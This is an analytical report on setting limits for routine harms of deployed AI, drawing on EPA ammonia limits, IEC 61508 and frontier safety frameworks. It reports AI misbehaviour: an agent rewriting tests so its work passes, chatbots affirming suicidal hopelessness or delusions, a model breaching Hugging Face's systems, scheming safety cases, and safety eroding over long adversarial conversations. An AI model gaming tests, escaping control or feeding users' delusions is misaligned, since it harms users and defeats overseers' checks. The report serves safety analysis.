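# Setting Safety Thresholds for the Routine Harms of Deployed AI

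## Limits for a single emergency and limits for daily exposure

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes two kinds of limit for ammonia, a gas used in fertilizer and many cleaning products. One is for people near a spill, who breathe the gas once, for several hours at most. The other is far lower and is for people who breathe it every day of their lives.

Many safety thresholds for artificial intelligence (AI) resemble the limits for a chemical spill. Developers and legislators wrote them for a single severe event, such as an attack that kills dozens of people. Crossing one of these *emergency thresholds* triggers safeguards, a halt or a report. But deployed AI systems also do *routine harm*, which recurs in ordinary use and is usually small or uncertain in each instance. For example, an assistant may overlook a sign of suicidal intent or give a false medical answer. Toxicologists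 and safety engineers already keep separate limits for rare and continuing exposure, and their practice is a reasonable starting point for setting limits on routine harm.

### Ammonia in an accident and over a lifetime

Emergency planners use Acute Exposure Guideline Levels (AEGLs) when a chemical escapes into the air. AEGLs are concentrations at which health effects may occur after an exposure that EPA's *Acute Exposure Guideline Levels for Airborne Chemicals* describes as once-in-a-lifetime, or rare. *Acute Exposure Guideline Levels (AEGLs)*, an archived guide for emergency responders, defines "acute" more strictly, as a single, non-repeated exposure of no more than eight hours.

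EPA's *About Acute Exposure Guideline Levels (AEGLs)* defines three levels by the severity of the effect. Above AEGL-1, people could feel notable discomfort or irritation that passes when the exposure stops. Above AEGL-2, they could suffer serious, long-lasting effects or lose some of their ability to escape, and above AEGL-3, they could die. EPA calculates each level for exposures of 10 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour, four hours and eight hours. The levels allow for infants, the elderly and people with asthma, but someone who responds unusually could still fall ill at a lower concentration.

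Exposure time matters more for some effects than for others. In EPA's *Ammonia Results*, AEGL-1 stays at 30 parts per million (ppm) for all five periods, while AEGL-3 falls from 2,700 ppm for 10 minutes to 390 ppm for eight hours. The AEGL-3 limit drops only about sevenfold for an exposure 48 times as long. If only the total amount of gas inhaled mattered, the eight-hour limit would be about 56 ppm. So one cannot calculate a long-exposure limit simply by dividing a short-exposure limit by the ratio of the two exposure times.

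For daily exposure, EPA instead uses the *reference dose*, which its *IRIS Glossary* defines as an estimate of how much of a substance a person could swallow every day for life, probably without any appreciable risk of harm. The estimate covers sensitive groups, and EPA says it may be uncertain by about a factor of ten. The *reference concentration* is the equivalent for air that people breathe continuously. EPA counts an exposure as chronic when it repeats over more than about a tenth of a human life. It also has intermediate categories and reference values for exposures of a day or less, so "acute" and "chronic" are best understood as the two ends of a scale.

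The reference concentration for ammonia is 0.5 milligrams per cubic metre (mg/m³), and EPA's *Toxicological Review of Ammonia Noncancer Inhalation* (2016) sets out the derivation. The agency started from a 1989 study of workers at a soda ash plant. Even the most exposed group had no more respiratory symptoms and no worse lung function than the comparison group, and EPA took 13.6 mg/m³, a cautious estimate of that group's average exposure, as a level without observed harm. But the workers breathed this air only on shift. EPA assumed that a worker inhales 10 cubic metres in an eight-hour shift, five days a week, and that a member of the public inhales 20 cubic metres a day, every day:

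13.6 × (10 ÷ 20) × (5 ÷ 7) ≈ 4.9 mg/m³

Dividing by an uncertainty factor of 10, which allows for people more susceptible than the workers, gives 0.5 after rounding.

To compare the two kinds of limit one has to convert the units. *Ammonia (CASRN 7664-41-7)*, an older summary of the evidence on the gas, equates 9.2 ppm with 6.4 mg/m³, which yields these approximate values:

| Limit for ammonia | Length of exposure | Meaning of the figure | ppm | mg/m³ |
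|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGL-3 | 10 minutes, once | Death possible above it | 2,700 | 1,880 |
| AEGL-3 | 8 hours, once | Death possible above it | 390 | 270 |
| AEGL-2 | 8 hours, once | Lasting injury possible above it | 110 | 77 |
| AEGL-1 | 8 hours, once | Passing discomfort possible above it | 30 | 21 |
| Reference concentration | Continuous, for life | Appreciable risk unlikely at it | 0.7 | 0.5 |

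The mildest emergency level is about 40 times the lifetime limit, and the eight-hour level for life-threatening effects is more than 500 times that limit. Exposure time only partly explains the gap, because an AEGL is the concentration above which an effect could appear, while EPA expects practically no effects at the reference concentration.

A limit also depends on whom it protects. *Regulations and Advisories*, a draft compilation of ammonia rules from the early 2000s, lists a workplace guideline of 25 ppm averaged over eight hours. That is nearly as high as AEGL-1, even though workers may be exposed to that level day after day. This is partly because occupational limits protect healthy adult workers, as AIHA, the American industrial hygiene association, points out, so they do not have to protect an infant who lives next to the plant.

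### Safety equipment on rare and on constant duty

Engineers face a similar problem with equipment that prevents accidents, such as a system that shuts a valve when pressure climbs too high. The general standard for such electronic systems is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its second edition, from 2010, is still in force, and the third is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

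The standard distinguishes safety functions by how often something calls on them. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a university course text, explains the modes. A low-demand function faces less than one demand a year on average, and a high-demand function faces one or more. A function in continuous mode runs as part of normal operation, as many machinery controls do. The standard also grades functions by how reliable they must be, from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 up to SIL 4. At SIL 2 the targets are:

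- for low demand, an average probability of failure of at least 1 in 1,000 and less than 1 in 100 *per demand*
- for high or continuous demand, an average frequency of dangerous failure of at least 1 in 10 million and less than 1 in 1 million *per hour*

A per-demand limit is unsuitable for functions that are needed often. For a rarely needed function, the accident rate is the rate of demands multiplied by the probability of failure on each demand. *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters*, an engineering article from the chip maker Analog Devices, works through what happens as demands become more frequent. A SIL 2 function at the weak end of its range fails once in 100 demands. With one demand a year, it lets through one accident a century. With one demand an hour, it lets through one every 100 hours, or roughly one a fortnight if the machine runs a single shift a day. That rate is intolerable,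 even though the function is as reliable as before. A target of one dangerous failure per million hours avoids this by holding accidents to about one a century however often the demands come. The two measures agree at about one demand per 10,000 hours, a little over a year, which is close to where the standard switches from one to the other.

Suppose an AI assistant has 10 million users who each send it 20 messages a day, or 7,300 a year (all figures are illustrative). A particular user might need a careful reply in a crisis once in several years, or never, so to them the safeguard looks like a low-demand function. The company that runs the assistant must expect such messages every day, so for the company the safeguard is in constant use. A target per demand may suit the user, but it doesn't by itself limit how many people the service fails in a year.

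### Hazard, harm, risk and exposure

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and *harm* is the actual damage to someone's health, money, rights or prospects. Lundteigen illustrates the difference with a washing machine. The rotating drum is a hazard even when nobody is near it. If the door opens while the drum turns, that is a hazardous event, and if someone then puts a hand in, the crushed fingers are the harm. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* makes a similar distinction for AI, using "AI hazards" for potential dangers and "AI incidents" for actual harms.

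*Risk* combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) both define it in roughly this way. The EPA glossary defines it more narrowly, as the probability of adverse effects from exposure. Leaving out severity is a drawback, but the definition is useful for routine harm because anyone who applies it must first state the exposure.

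In toxicology, *exposure* means contact between an agent and the outer boundary of the body. For an AI system, it means how much contact people have with it, measured in messages, sessions, decisions or time. The invented assistant has an exposure of 200 million messages a day. The *harm rate* is the number of harmful events per stated unit of exposure.

The word *benchmark* can mislead because AI researchers and toxicologists use it differently. In AI research, it means a fixed set of questions or tasks used to compare models. In toxicology, a benchmark dose is the dose that raises the frequency of an adverse effect above the background level by a chosen amount, usually 5 to 10 percent. A benchmark dose is therefore defined by the harm it causes, while an AI benchmark score may have no known relation to what happens to users.

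The word *threshold* can mislead in a similar way. EPA uses it for the dose below which no harmful effect is expected, so a toxicological threshold is a claim about bodies that researchers can get wrong. Koessler and colleagues use it for a value, fixed in advance, above which additional safety measures are deemed necessary. People choose an AI threshold of this kind, and it may or may not be near a point where harm begins. For routine harm, *limit* is therefore a safer word for the highest harm rate allowed.

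### Four things called thresholds in AI

A **capability threshold** is a level of ability, such as being able to give substantial help with a high-impact cyberattack, at which a model's developer adds safeguards or holds back the release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as the most common approach in frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies explain how they will handle severe risks.

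A **risk threshold** is a limit on how severe and how likely a harm may be. Koessler and colleagues give an example from US aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but much harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They advise using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds to make decisions. Companies do not always define an explicit risk threshold before setting capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for stating its risk tolerance only implicitly, through its capability levels.

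A **pass mark** is the score a model must reach on a test. A developer might require 990 acceptable replies to 1,000 scripted messages from people in distress (again an illustrative figure). The pass mark covers only those scripted messages, so its implications for real conversations depend on how closely the script resembles them and how often people in distress write.

A **reporting trigger** determines when a company must notify an authority. The EU AI Act has one for "serious incidents" and California's SB 53 has one for "critical safety incidents". *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that both laws usually require harm to have occurred before the duty to report begins. A reporting trigger does not define how much harm is acceptable, and a company can do a good deal of damage without reaching it.

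A system can meet the limits for a single emergency and still exceed those for daily exposure. A model might have none of the dangerous capabilities on its developer's list, pass its crisis test and trigger no report, yet do more harm in daily use than anyone would accept if they saw the total.

### Four examples of routine harm

*Crisis replies.* A user hints at suicide and the assistant answers only the practical question in the message. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for serious mental health problems such as psychosis or mania. That figure counts people at risk, not bad replies or injuries. The same share of the invented assistant's users would be 7,000 people.

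A biased hiring system ranks some applicants slightly lower because of their sex or ethnic origin. An applicant can't tell from one rejection that this happened. The bias shows only when someone compares many decisions, so exposure is most naturally counted in decisions.

An assistant might give false medical advice, such as misstating a dose or wrongly reassuring someone about a symptom. Many users will check the answer or ignore it, and a few will act on it, so the rate of false answers may be much higher than the rate of injuries.

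Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to repair a program until it passes its tests, and the agent cheats by rewriting the tests. The immediate loss may be an hour of an engineer's time, or there may be no loss until the faulty program fails in use. Exposure to this kind of harm would be counted in tasks.

Some routine harms have no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues use the term *standing conditions* for ongoing harms across a large population, with no single incident that an investigator could isolate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses the epidemiological term "endemic" for much the same thing. A harm is endemic when incidents, adjusted for exposure, settle at a persistently high level.

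### Where the chemical comparison breaks down

The comparison with ammonia is useful but limited, because messages, unlike milligrams of ammonia, are not interchangeable. A person might be unaffected by a thousand messages about recipes but injured by a single reply on a bad night. The number of messages therefore measures contact but is a poor proxy for dose. What people are exposed to also changes, because developers update their models and users shape the replies through what they write.

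A deeper difference is how the harm builds up. The human body makes ammonia itself and clears it. According to EPA, the air people exhale through the mouth can contain up to 2 mg/m³ of ammonia, four times the reference concentration, so it is plausible that small amounts do no damage. No such mechanism protects a job applicant from a biased ranking. Harms of that sort may have no safe level, so people would have to decide what rate they are willing to accept.

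The engineering comparison comes closer because it deals with failures and demands. But Lundteigen warns that the per-demand and per-hour measures leave out some types of failure, and that systematic faults, such as software errors, do not always fit into reliability calculations. A flaw that a model acquired in training is more like a software error than a worn valve, because it can produce the same bad answer for everyone who asks the same question.

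EPA can set the lifetime limit without asking what people who live near a fertilizer plant would lose by breathing less of the gas, because they gain nothing from breathing it. Users of an assistant usually gain something from the conversation, so a limit strict enough to make the assistant refuse every medical question would also cause harm.

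## AI thresholds built around single severe events

The leading AI companies publish detailed emergency thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have written related definitions into law. These thresholds and definitions are based mostly on how bad the worst outcome could be, and much less on how often a system does harm in ordinary use.

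### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of the three areas of ability it tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level the safeguards must also work during development, and OpenAI has committed to halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

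These thresholds are based on a model's capabilities rather than on the number of injuries or failures. OpenAI infers the danger from a *threat model*, an account of how someone could use a capability to cause severe harm.

OpenAI tracks a risk in this way only if it meets five criteria. An assistant missing signs of suicidal intent is a good test case because this routine harm can be fatal.

- **Plausible.** There must be a causal path from the AI's ability to severe harm. The path from a careless reply to one death is easy to describe, and with enough users and enough time it could lead to thousands. The harm arguably passes.
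- **Measurable.** OpenAI must have tests of ability that closely track the potential for severe harm. A developer can send a model scripted messages and count the missed hints, but that measures what the model tends to do, while OpenAI's tests look for the most it *can* do. The number of injuries also depends on who writes to the assistant and what they do next. This is a partial pass at best.
- **Severe.** One reply falls far short, but the total might not. OpenAI's definition sets no period for the count and doesn't require the deaths to come from one event. If one in 5,000 of the invented assistant's 10 million users came to grave harm through it, that would be 2,000 people (an illustrative figure).
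- **Net new.** The outcome must be one that people could not bring about with the tools of 2021, at least not at the same scale or cost, or by the same "threat actor". Friends and doctors missed signs of suicidal intent long before chatbots existed. One could argue that the scale is new, since a single flawed model can give the same poor reply to everyone. But the phrase "threat actor" suggests that OpenAI had attackers in mind, and here there is no attacker.
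- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People must feel the severe harm immediately, or it must be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. A death is certainly irremediable for the person who dies. A toll of thousands, however, builds up over months or years, and the company could correct the model after the first few cases.

The last criterion excludes routine harm most clearly. Without it, a large enough total could count as severe.

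OpenAI notes that its other safety measures cover many smaller harms, and it doesn't claim that these harms are unimportant. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the framework and assigned it to OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Persuasion can cause harm gradually, through many conversations that each seem harmless, and OpenAI decided to manage it without a capability threshold.

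### The framework under revision

The April 2025 framework is still the latest full version, but OpenAI is replacing parts of it. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out that Astra, another unreleased model, had reached the Critical level.

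On August 18, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a hold on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the framework dated back to 2023, and models were now approaching or reaching the critical thresholds its drafters had imagined.

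The old thresholds stayed in use in the meantime. On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, making it the first model to receive that label. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines for *safety cases*, structured arguments from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable, and mentioned that a framework to codify them was in preparation. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to the public, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement framework by early December 2026.

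So far the revision mostly concerns what a powerful model might do during training or inside the company. It also touches on one routine harm, agents cheating on tasks. OpenAI now treats cheating, deception and unauthorized access as problems that will become more dangerous as models gain abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks. This gives the company a reason to reduce cheating, but it does not limit how often an agent may cheat a customer.

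### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. Its basic structure goes back to version 3.0, from February, in which Anthropic describes "catastrophic risk" as the risk of the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It attaches no number of deaths or dollars. Version 3.0 has four thresholds:

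- significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make and use chemical or biological weapons
- significant help for stronger teams seeking weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19
- enough access and autonomy that an AI system could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams

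Anthropic has since revised the second and fourth, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). The company leaves other harms to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts, to keep this policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most.

Version 3.0 also changed what a threshold commits Anthropic to do. Earlier versions required the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. This argument is much weaker for routine harm, because a company that gives better replies to people in distress protects its own users whatever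 its competitors do.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Its Frontier Safety Framework groups them under misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend). In September 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Of all the company thresholds, this one comes closest to routine harm, because the influence builds up over a person's interactions with the model. But it still requires harm on a severe scale, and an assistant that gives bad advice by mistake would not normally meet it.

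DeepMind's researchers have been open about how much harm their safety work leaves out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines the company's argument that one of its models lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers found no definition of severe harm there, so they turned to a 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, which describes severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves it to society to decide which harms qualify. A harm that happens regularly would hardly count as severe by this description, because no single incident is nearly that large. Shah and colleagues also list mistakes as a separate category of risk, which the reviewers note is not covered by DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The framework would therefore leave out many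 false medical answers.

The reviewers objected that an outsider cannot check a claim about severe harm without knowing how much harm it covers. For their own work, they defined severe harm as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also criticised DeepMind for not explaining why it offered no similar assurance about less severe harms.

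### What the laws count

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, *from a single incident*. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

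Suppose the invented assistant contributes to one serious injury in every billion messages. It handles 73 billion messages a year, so 73 people would be seriously injured each year (these figures are also illustrative). That is more than 50 people, but each would be injured in a separate incident, so the injuries would not amount to a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however many years they continued.

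The law's reporting rule is broader in one respect. A "critical safety incident" includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. However, a model that gives a bad answer while under control does not trigger this part of the rule.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

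The EU AI Act has a much lower bar. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

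A single death is enough to count as a serious incident, and a biased hiring system might qualify without physically hurting anyone. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. But the duty still applies to individual incidents, so someone has to notice one and link it to the system.

These developers must also assess "systemic risk". The AI Act defines this partly by a model's reach and its effects on public health, safety and fundamental rights, so the definition can include harm that accumulates across a population. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply, names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

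OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the Californian and European rules, covers the same four. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May 2026, the company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The newer document refers to more than 50 "fatalities" from a single incident, whereas SB 53 also counts serious injuries. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing before release. It gives influence operations as an example, but the same reasoning applies to other harms that depend on how people use a system over time.

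The definitions differ enormously in scale:

| Source of the definition | Harm that counts | Must it come from one event? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not explicitly, but it must be instantaneous or irremediable |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | The most severe harms, with no figure | Not explicitly |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | Yes |
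| EU AI Act, serious incident | One death, or another listed serious harm | Yes, an incident or malfunction |

### Why designers reserve thresholds for severe events

The strongest reason for building thresholds around single severe events is that some harms leave no chance to learn from a mistake. OpenAI observes that experience with released models is a good guide to existing risks, but that a new kind of risk may call for safeguards against harms that have never happened. If an assistant misstates a drug dose, its developer can find the error through complaints or logs and correct it, but if a model helps someone release a new pathogen, the first evidence may be the pandemic. The developer then has to act before any harm occurs, based on the model's abilities alone, and a capability threshold makes that possible.

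This is a good reason to treat severe events differently, but a weaker one for setting no limit on routine harm. A company learns from small harms only if somebody counts them, and the correction comes too late for people already harmed, such as a person who took the wrong dose.

The second argument is about enforcement. Halting development is expensive, so a company needs to know exactly when it has to stop. OpenAI reduced its levels to two for this reason and tied each to specific commitments. The Astra episode suggests that such a trigger can work. After OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and kept many research tasks on hold until they met a stricter security standard. A precise rule also makes small lapses visible. For example, Anthropic (2026) reported that it once finished a round of evaluations three days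 after its three-month deadline.

The triggers are less clear in practice than on paper. By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for AI research, and considered its assessments more subjective than it would like. Its newer policy doesn't specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and instead recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety. Thresholds for severe events can therefore be vague, as those for routine harms can. With a limit on the rate of a routine harm, there are at least events to count, although finding them all may be hard.

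Finally, attention is limited. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would receive attention in proportion to their magnitude. Work on these risks does take substantial resources. The outside review of DeepMind's argument covered one model and one type of danger, and it took six people about a day a week for three months. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. No company could examine every clumsy reply that closely, but lighter checks, such as reviewing a sample of conversations, would take little away from the work on catastrophes.

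Thresholds that focus on extraordinary abilities can also miss severe events with ordinary causes. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case cite the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The outage was an accident, and the software needed no unusual ability to cause it. An AI system that makes small mistakes every day could do damage on a similar scale if its operator gave it control over something important enough.

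## How repeated use turns small failure rates into harm

Multiplying the rate of small mistakes by how much people use the system gives a useful first estimate of routine harm. But the estimate can be badly wrong about who is harmed, because failures cluster among certain users, in long conversations and in teams of AI agents.

### The unit of exposure

Suppose the invented assistant gives one harmful reply for every 200,000 messages. Its 10 million users each send 20 messages a day, and suppose a typical conversation contains ten of them. (All figures for this assistant are illustrative.) The same performance then looks like this:

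| Unit | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Per message | 1 in 200,000 |
| Per conversation | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Per user per day | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Per user per year | About 1 in 28 users meets at least one |
| Whole service per day | About 1,000 |
| Whole service per year | About 365,000 |

A company could truthfully advertise the figure in the first row, but a health ministry would probably care more about the one in the last. A failure rate of "one in 200,000" is almost meaningless without a unit. If it meant one in 200,000 users a year, the service would produce 50 harmful replies a year instead of 365,000.

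Even with a clear unit, counting messages can miss harm that builds over a conversation. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) tested three mental-health chatbots that had given suitable crisis resources in 85% to 92% of replies to direct questions about suicide. All three failed when a simulated patient only hinted at suicide over several turns. In the most common type of failure, the chatbot kept telling the patient that their hopelessness was understandable. Each reply sounded kind, but after 12 to 15 turns the patient was more hopeless than at the start. Someone grading the replies one at a time might find nothing wrong. The simulation was small, so it shows that such failures can happen but not how common they are.

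### From a rate to a number of people

The expected number of harmful events is the harm rate multiplied by the exposure:

0.000005 × 7,300 messages × 10,000,000 users = 365,000 harmful replies a year

To find the chance that one user meets at least one of them, start with the chance of avoiding them all. If the harm rate is p, a single message goes well with probability 1 − p, and n messages in a row go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one harmful reply is the remainder:

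1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − (1 − 0.000005)^7,300 ≈ 0.036

About 3.6% of users, or 358,000 people, would get at least one harmful reply within a year. This is slightly fewer than the 365,000 harmful replies because some people would get more than one.

A user's chance of having received a "one in 200,000" reply rises with each message. At 20 messages a day, it is about 31% after ten years, and someone who sends 200 a day reaches the same chance in one year. It never reaches 100%, and after 200,000 messages it is 63%.

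Most harmful replies would do little lasting damage. But if one in 1,000 led to a serious injury, they would cause about 365 serious injuries a year. That is more than seven times SB 53's figure of 50 people, though again these would be separate incidents. The developer might not anticipate the problem, because a test of 10,000 messages would most likely produce no harmful replies.

The least certain figure here is the estimate that one harmful reply in 1,000 leads to a serious injury. A company can look for harmful replies in its logs, but it rarely learns what the user did next. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the total would fall to about four serious injuries a year. It is therefore best to report harmful replies and injuries as separate estimates.

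### Rates that OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rates from real use, although these mostly describe warning signs and not harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has separate estimates for three groups of signs:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
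| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so their figures can't be added together. Some later authors have also merged the groups. Gomez and colleagues, for example, apply the 0.07% figure to psychosis, mania and suicidal ideation together, although OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning or intent alone is more than twice as high. OpenAI also warns that these conversations are so rare that small changes in method can alter the figures considerably, and that it has to accept some false alarms when detecting them.

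For the invented assistant, the suicide figures would mean 15,000 users a week and 100,000 messages a day. These are the cases the safeguard has to handle, and OpenAI did not publish how often it fails in ordinary use. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable replies about self-harm and suicide by 65%, but did not say from what level. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on the subject, the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time. The remaining 9% can't be used to estimate how many of the 100,000 daily messages would get bad replies, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and says the error rates do not represent average traffic.

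Anthropic's figures are per conversation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude over about a week in December 2025. They looked for, among other things, "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to believe something false. They rated it severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily.

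Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a conversation had actually misled the user, such as the user acting on a false belief, because a conversation with this potential may not mislead anyone. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations, a figure that includes conversations with only moderate potential. The true rate is probably higher, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

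That is about one in 2,100 conversations, compared with one in 20,000 for the invented assistant. The definitions are too different for a direct comparison, but the invented rate does not look exaggerated.

### Why some users meet far more failures

The formula for expected events still works when some messages are riskier than others, as long as p is the average over all messages, but the formula for one user's chance fails because it treats every user as equally at risk. Suppose all 365,000 harmful replies went to 1% of the invented assistant's users. The average would still be one in 200,000 messages, but the rate for those 100,000 people would be one in 2,000, and about 97% of them would get at least one harmful reply a year. The other 9.9 million users would get none, so the original estimate of 3.6% would be wrong for both groups.

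Real services fall between these extremes. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, values or actions in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which lowered the average because it made up about 40% of all use. The rate also rose with the user's vulnerability, and roughly one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

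OpenAI's figures suggest clustering too. If signs of psychosis or mania appeared at random in 0.01% of messages, about 0.2% of people who send 20 messages a week would show one in a given week. OpenAI's figure for users is only 0.07%. Unless most people send far fewer than 20 messages a week, a small group must be showing these signs repeatedly.

The same calculation can be applied within a conversation. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each between public chatbots and simulated users who were thinking about or planning suicide. An AI judge flagged harmful behaviour in the replies. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the two safest systems, averaged 1.4 flags per conversation. If the flags had fallen at random, about 75% of its conversations would have had at least one, but only 47% did. GPT-5.5 averaged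 2.1 flags, and 48% of its conversations had at least one, compared with an expected 88%. This is partly because a single reply can receive several flags, but a conversation that had gone wrong once was also more likely than average to go wrong again.

The worst known cases involve very heavy use. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Their logs contained 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person, counting both sides of the conversation. Because the study covered only people who reported harm, it cannot show how much heavy use raises the risk.

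Failures can also cluster when nobody is especially vulnerable. Suppose 50 employers use the same hiring system, which wrongly rejects 1% of applicants (again an illustrative figure). If its mistakes were independent, someone who applied to all 50 would have about a 40% chance of at least one wrongful rejection. But the system is likely to treat the same CV similarly each time. In the extreme case, all 50 employers would wrongly reject the same 1% of applicants and nobody else. The harm rate per decision is the same in both cases, but 50 wrongful rejections could keep someone out of work, which is much worse than the nuisance of a single one.

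### Longer conversations

The simple formula also treats the hundredth message in a conversation as no riskier than the first. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested whether this holds when a user keeps pressing for something harmful. They gave three openly available models two opening requests, one for specialised medical advice that should come from a professional and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played the user and kept pursuing the request. A separate safety model, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

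For short conversations, the researchers generated two alternatives at every turn and followed every branch as far as the assistant's sixth reply. They did this ten times for each model and request. Following every branch for longer would have taken too much computing power, so they sampled 2,500 single-track conversations per model and request and continued those to the 51st reply. The share of safe replies fell in every case:

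| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
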